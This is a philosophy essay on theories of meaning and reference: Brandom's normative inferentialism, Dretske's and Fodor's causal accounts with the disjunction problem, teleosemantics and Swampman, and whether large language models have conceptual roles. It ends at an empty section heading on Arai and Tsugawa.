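A norm that connects "rabbit" with rabbits would exclude many rival interpretations, but Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes that the norm people are following. Brandom takes this question seriously. According to Hattiangadi's *Making it Implicit* (2003), Brandom understands it as a dilemma in his main book, *Making It Explicit* (1994).

If people had to keep a rule in mind to follow it, they would face the same regress of rules as Jones did when explaining "+" by counting. If the rule is instead a regularity in what people do, their behaviour fits quus just as well as plus. Brandom calls regularities like quus *gerrymandered* and concludes that there is no such thing as *the* regularity in someone's past behaviour. He also rejects appeals to dispositions for Kripke's reason, that they leave no room for mistakes.

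Brandom instead holds that norms are *implicit in practice*. People can treat an action as incorrect before anyone can state the rule it breaks. He imagines early hominids who couldn't yet talk but who beat one another with sticks as punishment. Some punishments consist of a change in normative status, such as the loss of a right. Brandom's readers often describe the account as "norms all the way down" because people can punish wrongly as well as rightly, so the explanation never reaches a level at which there are only regularities.

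Hattiangadi argues that the punishments are as open to gerrymandering as the behaviour they were supposed to correct. In her example, John points at something and says, "That's red," and some time later Emma punishes him. He may have broken a commitment to say that the thing isn't blue, or a commitment to say that it isn't *grue*. ("Grue" is Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise.) Emma can't settle this by thinking that John is committed to "not blue", because her ability to think is part of what Brandom is trying to explain.

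The problem isn't specific to colours. Suppose Emma has always hit John for calling hares rabbits. Her behaviour fits a norm against calling hares rabbits, and also a norm against doing so before the year 2100. If a third hominid punishes Emma for hitting John on the wrong occasions, those punishments are finite too. A further level of assessment gives us more behaviour to interpret, but it doesn't determine which interpretation is right.

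Pereplyotchik defends Brandom against the related charge of circularity. Critics assume that treating someone as committed is a propositional attitude with its own content, which would mean that Brandom explains content in terms of content. Pereplyotchik blames this assumption on Brandom's misleading term "practical attitude" and prefers to speak of stances that creatures embody in how they act. This answers the charge, since Emma can turn on John without thinking anything about him. But it doesn't help with the gerrymandering, because the less content her stance has, the less it can do to select one norm.

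Hattiangadi also considers whether *we*, as interpreters of the hominids, could supply what is missing. Brandom sometimes writes as if their behaviour counts as making or breaking commitments because we interpret it that way, and an anthropologist does have to rely on her own standards to make sense of strangers. But the hominids were meant to show how implicit norms come before anyone's ability to attribute norms explicitly. Saying that they have norms only because we attribute them reverses Brandom's order of explanation.

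### Whether norms are a place to stop

Perhaps Brandom should treat norms as basic and not try to explain them. Much of *Making It Explicit* does start from practices that already have norms, and on this reading the hominids illustrate the account but don't ground it. Hattiangadi finds this reading uncharitable, because Brandom says he means to satisfy the conditions that Wittgenstein's arguments set. He also explains normative statuses by attitudes, and attitudes by dispositions to punish, which would be odd if he thought no explanation was available. She suggests that he is closer to a dispositional theory than he admits, and that its defenders should try to make it work. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, thinks the book can be read as neither reductive nor circular, but only if we correct Brandom's own description of his project.

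A less drastic option is to accept some indeterminacy. The blog post *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) suggests that the norms in a practice might be determinate *enough*. People's dispositions rule out some of the norms that fit their actual behaviour, and the ways they correct each other rule out more. The post connects this with Brandom's later work on Hegel, in which he compares concept users to judges. A judge who decides a new case has to present the earlier decisions as gradually revealing what the law was all along, and later judges will treat her decision the same way.

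This is a fair description of how laws and concepts develop, and it may be enough for many purposes, since it doesn't matter which of two norms we have if they differ only in cases nobody will ever meet. But if the precedents fit two norms that disagree about the next case, the judge's decision selects one of them, and she can't also be discovering that it was already in force. On this view a concept becomes more determinate as people use it, which isn't what most of us suppose about "plus".

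Pereplyotchik argues for starting with norms anyway, because theories that explain content by causes or dispositions have trouble explaining what the words "cause" and "disposition" themselves mean. Brandom can apply his theory to its own vocabulary because he holds that words like "ought" let people state commitments they already undertake in practice. That would be an advantage in scope, but a theory can cover its own vocabulary without showing that Jones means plus.

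Brandom can reasonably end his explanation at norms if it is reasonable to end one at facts about meaning. Boghossian argued that Kripke had no good objection to irreducible facts about what people mean, and Brandom could say the same about irreducible facts about what a practice requires. He would still have told us a good deal about how meaning is connected with commitment, challenge and agreement, but he would have no better answer to the sceptic than someone who says that Jones simply means plus.

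### Truth beyond agreement

Brandom holds that a community can be wrong about what its own words apply to, even if people's attitudes create norms. He begins with what a scorekeeper does when she credits somebody with knowledge. She attributes a belief and an entitlement to it, and she endorses the belief herself. On his account, taking the belief to be *true* is just endorsing it, not describing a further property that it has.

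Every scorekeeper therefore distinguishes between what others believe and what is so. She can draw the same distinction for her whole community and say that everyone is mistaken. The test that distinguished "The tie is blue" from a claim about entitlement also distinguishes "The ring is copper" from "Everyone accepts that the ring is copper", because "Some people doubt that the ring is copper" rules out only the second.

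It remains puzzling how people could create a norm whose requirements none of them fully knows. When two friends agree to toss a coin to decide who pays the bill, their agreement makes the result binding but doesn't determine how the coin lands. Similarly, speakers might bind themselves to use "copper" in accordance with what copper is like, though their agreement doesn't determine its melting point.

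Gideon Rosen, whose criticism Hattiangadi mentions, doubts that treating something as correct could come first and make it correct. Money is money partly because people take it to be, but those attitudes already have content, which is what Brandom's account is trying to explain. The two friends likewise have to understand what they are agreeing to.

Fodor and Lepore also object that a theory of inference can't leave out the relation between symbols and the world, because good inferences preserve truth and truth is such a relation. Brandom accepts that good inferences preserve truth, but he defines truth as what good inferences preserve. He also agrees that the correct inferences are the ones that rely on true background claims. He adds that every speaker wants to say this, though each has a slightly different view of which claims are true. This explains why a majority can't settle which inferences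 are correct, but it doesn't explain what makes one speaker right about copper and another wrong.

The melting point of copper determines what follows from calling a coin "copper" only if the word already applies to copper, and not to every reddish metal that people have called copper. Past uses can't settle what the word applies to, because they include mistakes and Brandom has ruled out deriving a norm from the pattern of past uses. The metal itself, and the samples that people smelted, traded and tested while learning to use the word, distinguish copper from its lookalikes.

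## Causal and functional accounts of reference

Causal theorists try to explain reference by connections like the one between copper and the people who traded it. They want to start with facts that involve neither meaning nor correctness, such as what causes a state and how reliably, whereas Brandom starts with correct and incorrect moves in a practice.

Causal and functional accounts of reference usually begin with thoughts and aim to explain words through the thoughts they express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons for this order. Thinking creatures seem to have evolved before systems of communication, infants show sophisticated abilities before they understand any language, and some thinking animals are not social. Even if a name like "Aristotle" refers to its bearer through a long chain of speakers, somebody at the start of the chain had to be thinking of him.

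Simple examples also make the approach attractive. A fuel gauge carries information about a tank, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age, although neither gives reasons for anything. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, calls information "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured".

### Dretske's definition of information

Fred Dretske adapted the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information a channel carries, to say *what* information a particular signal carries. On his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F exactly when

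P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A gauge's reading carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of petrol, given that reading, is one, and it was lower without the reading. Background knowledge matters because a chess player who knows that a knight is on one of two squares can learn where it is from the news that it isn't on the other.

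The probabilities have to reflect laws, not coincidences. A thermometer in one flat carries no information about the flat next door, even if both are at 72°F, because it would have shown 72°F whatever the neighbours did with their heating. For the same reason, when two properties merely happen to go together, a state can carry information about one and not the other. If every sphere in a room happens to be plastic, a state can carry the information that something is spherical but not that it is plastic.

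Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of one. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that *s* is F (probability 0.91) and the information that *s* is G (also 0.91), but not that *s* is both, since the joint probability might be as low as 0.82. Information would also be lost as it passed from one signal to another. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A less than 0.9 probable. Finally, high probability is not enough for knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from the contents of the bag alone that the ball is red.

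In his commentary *Probability and information*, Suppes called Dretske's requirement of a probability of one a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. The usual worry is that hardly anything has a probability of one, since even a good voltmeter's spring might go limp. Dretske answers that we treat some conditions, such as the stiffness of the spring, as fixed when we ask what a reading shows. He admits that the choice of conditions has "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element".

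Brandom's barn façade example relies on the same freedom, because the reliability of the man looking at the barn depends on which region we choose. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that we needn't choose a region, because each façade matters to the extent that the man was likely to be in front of it. This is a good reply for a theory of knowledge that can use degrees of probability, but it is less useful to Dretske because he has to set the probability of some possibilities at exactly zero.

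### Horses, cows and the disjunction problem

Information in Dretske's sense can't be false, but beliefs can, so the content of a belief can't simply be the information it carries. A numerical example shows how hard it is to explain false beliefs in terms of information. Suppose a farmhand's brain enters a state, H, whenever she sees a horse, and also when she sees a cow on a dark night. Over a year she sees a thousand animals.

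| Animal seen | Sightings | Times H occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 475 | 475 |
| Cow in good light | 300 | 0 |
| Cow on a dark night | 25 | 25 |
| Sheep | 200 | 0 |

We would like to say that H means *horse* and that she was wrong 25 times. But if these frequencies reflect the underlying probabilities, then

P(horse | H) = 475/500 = 0.95,
P(horse or cow on a dark night | H) = 500/500 = 1.

H also occurs on all 500 occasions when there is a horse or a cow on a dark night. Before H is taken into account, the probability of this disjunction is only 0.5, so it meets both of Dretske's conditions, and *horse* does not. If H means what it carries information about, then H is correct in all 25 cases where the animal is a cow. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would let H carry the information that there is a horse, but the disjunction would still be more probable given H.

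Fodor objected that counting only what happens in good light, where H occurs only with horses, doesn't explain why H should still mean *horse* after dark. We could equally say that H means *horse* by day and *horse or cow* by night, and we need a reason to reject this that doesn't rely on what H means.

Dretske's own answer appeals to learning. Blue on a map can mean that there is water somewhere even if there isn't, because map-makers use blue to indicate water. He thinks a brain state can acquire a similar role when a child learns what birds are from examples and corrections. The lessons develop a state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later sets it off, the child has misrepresented the aeroplane as a bird.

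Fodor replied that nobody can say exactly when learning stops and mistakes begin. He also argued that if a cow on a dark night would have set off H during the lessons, the farmhand's training fits the disjunctive content as well as it fits *horse*. We can't rule out the disjunction by saying that her teacher meant horses, because that relies on the content of the teacher's intentions. Correction helps Dretske somewhat, since a teacher could show her cows at night and teach her not to respond to them. But no course of lessons covers every confusable animal in every light, so some disjunction will always fit the training.

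Dretske has a better answer to another rival interpretation, on which a child's concept of water means *oxygen*. The problem arises because anything that carries the information that a substance is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. He says we can test the child on rust or air, which contain oxygen but won't prompt the child's response to water. The test depends on finding oxygen without water. No similar test can distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because neither ever appears without the other.

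### Rabbit, light and retina

When someone sees a rabbit, light from the animal forms a pattern on the retina, nerve signals follow, and eventually a thought occurs. If every step is perfectly reliable, the thought carries information about the light and the retina as well as the rabbit. In practice, the thought probably correlates better with the retinal pattern than with the rabbit, since a good fake can produce the same pattern. The *distance problem* is to explain why the thought is about something at one point in this causal chain and not another.

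Dretske notes that indefinitely many sensory inputs, with no physical property in common, can lead to the same thought. No single retinal pattern is a good candidate for what a thought about rabbits refers to, because a rabbit running away produces a different image from one sitting up. But a long disjunction of all the patterns that rabbits produce is still a candidate, and it correlates with the thought at least as well as rabbits do.

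In section V of *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation* (also chapter twelve of his book *Tales of the Mighty Dead*), Brandom describes a trained physicist who looks into a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible trails, and reports a mu meson without inferring it. Her response is linked to a series of events that includes the meson, a hooked vapour trail and an image on her retina. Brandom says that her report is about mesons because of the inferential role of the concept she applies. For example, "it is much smaller than a finger" follows from "it is a mu meson" but not from "it is a hooked vapour trail".

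This explains how two physicists could respond to the same trail in the same way while one reports a meson and the other a trail. But the inference to "smaller than a finger" helps only if "smaller" and "finger" already refer to sizes and fingers. If the reference of every word is in question at once, as in the permutation argument, each inference connects one uninterpreted word with another. Brandom's proposal also leaves out creatures that make no such inferences. A frog has no theory of flies, yet its visual states seem to be about something in front of it, not its own retina.

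### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor offered a different way to distinguish mistakes from correct uses, based on the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses and not the reverse. The farmhand would never take a cow for a horse if horses had no effect on her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation, applied to the horse, H means *horse* if

1. it is a law that horses cause H;
2. anything else that causes H does so only because horses do, while horses would still cause H if the other things did not;
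3. this dependence holds at a given time, and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

If the farmhand were changed so that horses no longer caused H, cows on dark nights would stop causing it too, because they did so only by looking like horses. If she were instead given better eyesight, cows would stop causing H but horses would still cause it. The cow connection depends on the horse connection and not the other way round, so H means *horse*, and she was wrong 25 times. Even if cows caused most occurrences of H, those occurrences would still be mistakes, which no account based on conditional probability can allow.

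Condition 3 deals with conditioning. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, but salivation doesn't mean *food*. Once a dog has learned to salivate at the bell, it may keep doing so for a while even if food no longer makes it salivate.

The first objection is that some causes bypass perception. A surgeon could produce H by stimulating the right neurons with an electrode, and this would work even if horses did not cause H, so condition 2 fails. Presumably the same is true of every brain state, in which case the theory applies to almost nothing.

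The distance problem arises here too. Suppose, unrealistically, that horses cause H through a single retinal pattern. If horses changed colour and shape, they would no longer produce the pattern, but the pattern would still cause H. But if the pattern stopped causing H, horses would stop causing it too. The horse connection therefore depends on the retinal one, and the theory implies that H means the pattern. If horses instead cause H through many patterns, each pattern can cause H without the others, so there is no single connection on which all the rest depend, and the theory assigns H no content.

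Kinds that speakers can't tell apart cause another difficulty for Fodor's account. Two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, are both called jade. For people who couldn't distinguish them, anything that stopped one from prompting "jade" would also have stopped the other. Each mineral's connection with the word depends on the other's, so by Fodor's conditions the word could not mean either mineral. It could not mean *jade* either, because the word's connection with jade and its connections with the two minerals also depend on each other.

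Several critics complain more generally that the theory assumes what it should explain. H is a chemical event in the brain, and it is unclear why a cow's power to cause it should depend on a horse's. If we answer that the farmhand *takes* the cow for a horse, we are already describing what she is thinking. Fodor could say instead that the cow looks like a horse in the dark and causes H through the same visual features. This answer doesn't appeal to meaning, but it makes H's link to the features basic and its link to the horse secondary, which brings back the distance problem. I think this is the most serious objection, because it suggests that the dependence Fodor describes usually results from content.

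### Fodor on "gavagai"

Asymmetric dependence can't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because we can't break a thought's connection to one and keep its connection to the other. Other causal theories have the same problem. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan observes that the relations these theories rely on connect our thoughts to cows, but also to cow stages or undetached cow parts.

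Fodor accepted this in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) and turned for help to how people combine predicates. Brook and Stainton (1997) retell his argument in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, using rabbits instead of triangles. Suppose we want to know whether a speaker's word "rabbit" means *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part*. She also has an expression that means either *front half of a rabbit* or *part of the front half of a rabbit*. To find out, we ask whether she would ever accept "A is a rabbit and a front half of a rabbit".

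Fodor considers whether a speaker would ever accept the sentence "A is a rabbit and A is the front half of a rabbit." If her words mean what ours do, she never will, since nothing is both a whole rabbit and only the front half of one. But if her word "rabbit" applies to undetached parts of rabbits, and "front half of a rabbit" to undetached parts of the front half, she should accept the sentence when "A" stands for an undetached ear, which is both. Fodor concludes that if she always rejects it, "rabbit" means *rabbit*.

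A defender of the parts reading can reinterpret "and" so that "A is F and G" means that A belongs to a single whole that is both an F and a G. No single whole is both a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit, so the speaker would reject the sentence even though her words apply to parts. Fodor can reply that "and" doesn't mean this if she always infers "A is F and G" from "A is F" and "A is G". On the parts reading, an ear satisfies both premises but not the conclusion. But to check this, we need to know that "A" stands for the same thing each time, and Quine's original point was that the speakers' way of expressing sameness can also be reinterpreted. Fodor's test therefore complicates the parts reading but doesn't eliminate it.

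With this test, Fodor also concedes something to inferentialists. He had hoped to explain content by connections between symbols and the world, and now needs the speaker's inferences as well. The concession is limited, because he uses only inferences involving a logical word, and he understands these as changes from one symbol to another inside one person's head. His argument supports a mixed theory, in which causal connections exclude dogs and inferences count against rabbit parts. It doesn't support Brandom's claim that content comes from a social practice, because it doesn't require other speakers, commitments or norms.

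Brook and Stainton doubt that Fodor can let inference contribute so little to content. If some inferences contribute, he has to separate those that depend on the logic of "and" from those that depend on evidence about rabbits, and Quine had questioned whether anyone can draw such a line. They also find no mechanism linking the speaker's refusal to combine two symbols to the fact that nothing satisfies both. Without one, Fodor has not yet shown that a difference in how she handles the symbols is a difference in what they mean.

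Brook and Stainton would prefer to rely on causation alone. A rabbit and its undetached ear have different causal powers, so they affect a speaker differently even though both are always present. Brook and Stainton think it plausible that the rabbit's powers maintain the connection with the word, and so "rabbit" means *rabbit*. This would avoid any appeal to inference, but it isn't clear that the causal details favour rabbits over rabbit parts. The speaker sees different parts at different sightings, and although the whole animal is there every time, so is some rabbit part or other.

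### Functions and the possibility of error

A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. *Teleosemantics* uses this feature of functions to explain error. On this view, a state misrepresents when something goes wrong in how it performs its function or helps another system perform its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most supporters take an item's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected items of its type for. Pumping blood is a function of hearts because earlier hearts were selected for it, whereas the thumping noise they make is only a side effect.

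An item can be there because of something it does without that being its function. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current flow, and the current keeps him gripping, but conducting electricity isn't the function of his grip. Larry Wright, who proposed an early analysis of functions as effects that explain why an item is there, accepted the counterexample and added that the effect must be of the right kind, such as an adaptive one.

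Supporters also disagree about which processes confer functions. Fodor doubted that evolution could select individual brain states for representing film stars and skyscrapers, and most human concepts are too recent for that. Dretske and David Papineau appealed to learning, while Ruth Millikan also allowed selection among copied ideas and practices. If learning is enough, the farmhand's H could acquire a function during her lifetime, and training might also give functions to the internal states of a neural network.

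A theory of reference can be both causal and functional. On Karen Neander's version, a simple state represents F if its function is to be *caused* by F. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, compares this with a version on which the state's function is to *covary* with F. The two versions can assign different contents. For example, a state that dark clouds cause in an animal may covary with rain that hasn't fallen yet, but that rain can't cause the state.

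### What the frog represents

Frogs snap at small, dark things that move past them. In the wild these are usually flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet thrown in front of it. Certain cells in the frog's visual system respond in both cases. Teleosemantic theories differ on whether the frog has made a mistake about the pellet because they focus on different parts of the system.

| Theory | How it assigns content | What the frog's state represents | The pellet |
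|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The condition that lets the systems *using* the state do their job in the normal way | Frog food | A mistake |
| Neander | What the system *producing* the state has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving | Not a mistake |
| Nicholas Shea | The condition whose correlation with the state best explains how the behaviour achieves its selected or learned result | Roughly, a nutritious flying object | A mistake |

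Millikan reasons that the frog's tongue and stomach benefit from the state only when food is there, whether or not the food is dark. Neander reasons that the cells are there to detect certain visible features, and that they do this correctly when they respond to a pellet. On her theory, a damaged frog that responded to something large and slow would misrepresent it. Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), asks which correlation explains the frog's success, and the state's correlation with food explains it more directly than its correlation with darkness.

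Neander's answer fits neuroscientists' explanation of how the frog processes what it sees, while Millikan's fits the explanation of why snapping benefited the frog. Both explanations are correct, and selection favoured cells that responded to small, dark, moving things because those things were food. We therefore can't use a history of selection to identify which condition is the content until we decide which part of that history counts. The same dispute arises over the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a rabbit with neurons that fire at dogs. Supporters say that its ancestors survived by avoiding dogs, not things that look like dogs. A critic can answer that they survived by avoiding predators.

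*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports that this indeterminacy has led people to think the whole naturalistic project might fail. That seems too pessimistic in the frog's case. A frog behaves the same way whichever content we assign to its state, so that state may have no content more specific than the evidence suggests. Humans do distinguish food from small, dark objects, and a theory that couldn't find this difference in us would have a more serious problem.

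Teleosemantics handles the distance problem better. The frog's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to things in the pond, and not the reverse, because catching those things kept the frog's ancestors alive. Neander uses this difference between means and ends to rule out the retina as the referent. Unlike Brandom's solution, hers doesn't require the frog to make inferences.

It is less clear how far the theory extends. *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, a commentary on Neander's 2017 book, notes that she restricts her account to low-level, non-conceptual cognition, on the assumption that simple cases will eventually shed light on others. Brandom thinks that Dretske, Fodor and Millikan are all weakest at explaining what distinguishes beliefs from other states that indicate things. The frog's state can be wrong, at least on Millikan's account,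 so it meets one requirement for content that the rusting iron in Brandom's examples does not. That is some progress on Brandom's challenge, but it isn't enough to show that the frog has beliefs.

### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and seems to recognise his house. Swampman's states have no history of selection or learning, so on most versions of teleosemantics they have no functions, and therefore no content. On these versions, when Swampman looks at a rabbit and says "rabbit", he isn't thinking about rabbits or anything else. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists theories by Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander among those that conflict with the intuition that he is thinking about rabbits.

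Supporters reply that they are describing what content is, not what we ordinarily take it to be. People can recognise water without knowing its chemistry, and recognising thoughts in others may likewise tell us little about what thoughts consist in. In a world without coincidences as large as the one that creates Swampman, anything that behaves like a thinker has the right sort of history. Shea's theory makes the case even less of a problem, because Swampman's states could begin to acquire functions as soon as learning, or their contribution to his survival, had stabilised his behaviour.

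The reply works if the objection rests only on intuition. But Swampman's states would guide him around obstacles from the first minute, and we would naturally explain this by saying that he saw them. A supporter has to say that this explanation is false of Swampman and true of Davidson, although the same events take place in both brains.

Fodor's theory avoids this result. Brook and Stainton point out that it depends on what *would* cause a state, so Swampman can think about rabbits before he has met one. They add that this makes another case harder to explain. Suppose a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. People there seem to think about XYZ when they say "water", while we think about H₂O. But each of us would respond in the same way to both liquids, so our dispositions don't distinguish our thoughts from theirs. Fodor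 replies that there is no such planet in our world or in any world similar enough to matter. A theory based on actual history can explain the difference directly, but it implies that Swampman can't think about rabbits before he has met one.

### Which rivals survive

A permuted interpretation gives "Flopsy is here" the same truth conditions as the ordinary one, so the sentence has the same probability under both, given any signal. Dretske's formula therefore can't exclude the dog as the referent of "Flopsy". The causal channel does exclude the dog, since it leads back to the rabbit and determines which thing *s* is. Theories that appeal only to correlation can't exclude the dog, or even Quine's cosmos minus the rabbit, which has a rabbit-shaped gap wherever the rabbit is.

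| Theory | The dog | Undetached rabbit parts | Light or retinal patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's information | Excluded by the causal channel | Survive | Survive |
| Asymmetric dependence | Excluded | Survive without help from inference | Survive |
| Teleosemantics | Excluded | Survive | Excluded if means and ends differ |

The functional theories don't rule out undetached rabbit parts as the referent of "rabbit", because an animal that benefits from catching or avoiding a whole animal benefits in the same way from catching or avoiding its undetached parts. A frog can't swallow a fly without swallowing the fly's undetached parts. A theorist who calls an explanation in terms of flies better than one in terms of fly parts is relying on a preference among explanations, not on a further causal fact.

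The challenge from quus is hardest for Dretske. The probability that 68 + 57 = 125 is one whatever signal anyone receives, so the sum fails his second condition and no signal carries the information that it is true. Numbers don't send signals either. The empirical version is no easier for him. Before 2100, every signal that carries the information that something is a rabbit also carries, together with the date, the information that it is *either a rabbit before 2100 or a hare after that*. Lessons given today can't include the cases that would distinguish the two contents.

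Fodor can exclude the hares by saying that they wouldn't cause "rabbit" thoughts after 2100 either, except by mistake. He can also explain why Smith, who forgets to carry, is wrong to say that 19 + 19 is 28. If she learned to carry, her wrong answers would disappear and her right ones would remain, but if she couldn't add at all, she wouldn't give the wrong ones. This improves on the simple dispositional theory, but it doesn't help with a version of quus that differs from plus only for numbers too long for anyone to read, because both functions fit every answer Jones could give. As with jade, there is no one-way dependence between the two connections.

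Millikan replied to Kripke directly in a 1990 essay about hoverflies. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye. Millikan imagined a rival rule that agrees with this one in every case hoverflies have met but requires something different in others. She argued that the rival rule's extra clause did nothing to explain why past males caught females, so following that clause isn't part of the fly's function.

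For the same reason, Jones's training would give her the function of adding, not "quadding", since teachers rewarded her answers for being sums. This is the best of the three replies because it relies on what explains past success, not just on which answers succeeded. It resembles Lewis's preference for functions that need no "otherwise" clause, but makes that preference part of a causal explanation. The sceptic can still propose that Jones's function is to add numbers *of a length people can read*. This would explain her past success equally well, and would leave longer sums without a correct answer.

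## Whether language models reason in the way inferentialists require

On causal theories, a word refers through a causal link to the things it is about, and a model trained only on text has at most a secondhand link. Inferentialism seems to suit such a model better, because its training text is full of people's reasoning about rabbits and kettles. But inferentialists disagree about whether the relevant reasoning takes place within a single thinker or, as Brandom argues, in a practice where speakers hold one another to what they say.

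### Roles inside one thinker

According to *conceptual role semantics*, the meaning of a word or thought is the part it plays in one thinker's perception, reasoning and decisions. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, the philosopher Ned Block (1997) includes in this role the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances, but leaves out effects that have nothing to do with reasoning. If happy thoughts strengthen the immune system, that effect isn't part of their meaning. The theory fits terms such as "force" and "mass", which students can't define one at a time and have to learn together by solving problems with them.

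Block (1986) gives a more detailed example, in which a thinker has stored "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal" in an internal code. The symbol → means "if ... then" if it has the right effects on the thinker's other states. Adding "Felix is a cat" should tend to produce "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" should tend to produce "Felix is not a cat". Asking whether Felix is an animal should start a search for "Felix is a cat".

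The difference between Block and Brandom is important for language models, although surveys often put them under one heading, as *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* does. Someone who could trace every cause and effect in a woman's brain could in principle work out the conceptual role, in Block's sense, of each of her thoughts. That would not be enough to work out her commitments, in Brandom's sense, because these, like whether she is married, depend partly on how other people treat her. Likewise, someone who knew everything that goes on inside a language model could in principle work out its conceptual roles, but not its commitments, if it has any.

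Block's account has its own difficulty with error. If Smith always forgets to carry when adding, the conceptual role of "+" for Smith includes that mistake. Likewise, the conceptual roles in a model include any mistakes it regularly makes. Block reports that supporters disagree about whether to describe roles by what thinkers actually infer or by what they ought to infer, and he calls the view more a framework than a theory.

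### Two-factor theories

Conceptual role also seems not to determine reference. Block imagines a double of himself on the planet where the liquid called "water" is XYZ. Each man notices that his trousers are on fire, remembers that "water" puts out fires, and jumps into the nearest pool. Their thoughts play the same role, but one man is thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

*Two-factor* theories therefore divide meaning into an internal and an external part. The internal part is conceptual role, which includes nothing outside the body, and it explains why both men jump. The external part connects each man's thought with the liquid around him, and a causal theory of reference could supply it. In other cases the external part is the same and the internal part differs. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" are about one person, but someone who doesn't know that may accept only the first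 sentence.

Not everyone divides meaning in this way. Gilbert Harman extends conceptual roles into the world to include the things a person sees and handles. His version resembles Brandom's broad notion of inferential role but leaves out the social norms. *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* argues instead that internal roles are enough to explain how a thinker understands language.

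Fodor and Lepore asked what connects role and reference. If the two are separate, a sentence could have the role of "Water is greenish" and yet be true exactly when 3 is a prime number. Block answers that conceptual role semantics doesn't restrict which roles go with which truth conditions, and that anyone who believes in both has to explain how they are related. His 1986 paper suggests a better answer, which is that a thought's internal role determines what the thought refers to *given* the thinker's surroundings. Block would therefore have been thinking about XYZ if he had grown up on the other planet. A role of that kind couldn't go with just any truth condition.

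On a two-factor theory, a model trained only on text could have rich conceptual roles and still fail to refer to anything.

### Piantadosi and Hill's case for conceptual roles in models

Well before the current models existed, researchers who study language processing were divided on whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Van Duijn and colleagues report that about half of those surveyed in 2022 agreed that it could. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that it could not. They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. The octopus could use the word "coconut" but couldn't pick out a coconut, so they concluded that it had not learned what the word means.

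In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that Bender and Koller assume that meaning depends on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion", although no such things exist. Their best example is "postage stamp". Stamps could be made of clear glass, be too small to see, or consist of a scent that intelligent ants put on their letters. Someone who had never considered these possibilities would still recognise such things as stamps, because she knows that a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, the concept consists largely in its relations to payment, letters and delivery.

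Text is evidence of these relations because people's concepts produced it, just as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity. Piantadosi and Hill add a comparison with dynamical systems, where a record of one changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions. A string of words may likewise preserve more of its author's thinking than we would expect.

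Whether a model has learned the relations is an empirical question, and the paper holds that neither the model's training data nor its objective can answer it. Researchers have to look at how the model's internal states relate to one another. By 2022 some had aligned the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them without a dictionary. Others had found that a model trained on text arranged colour words much as people arrange colours. The paper also cites AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions.

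The examples show that reference isn't the whole of meaning, but not that a system could have meanings if *none* of its words referred to anything. There are no aphid-sized accordions, but there are aphids and accordions, and the account of stamps relies on letters and payments. Piantadosi and Hill also say that having the right relations between concepts "allows you to determine the reference". The permutation argument makes that doubtful, because a permuted interpretation changes the referents but keeps every inference among sentences. They can give up this claim without much loss, since they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They would still have a case that models have much of the internal part of meaning.

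Some of their evidence is also only indirectly about inference. The vectors for "hot" and "cold" may lie close together because the words appear in similar sentences, but the words exclude each other. A more informative test is to tell a model that the soup is hot and see whether it denies that the soup is cold. Models now carry out far longer chains of reasoning than they did in 2022, so this part of the case has become stronger.

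In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words could have literal meanings only if the model had certain intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have them. Piantadosi and Hill had answered a similar charge by saying that a model's sentences come from internal states with conceptual roles, and that those roles therefore determine what the model means by the sentences. This answer assumes that conceptual roles are sufficient for content, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject. The two sides could agree on every fact about how a model works and still disagree about whether conceptual roles are sufficient.

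### Arai and Tsugawa's case that models fit Brandom's semantics

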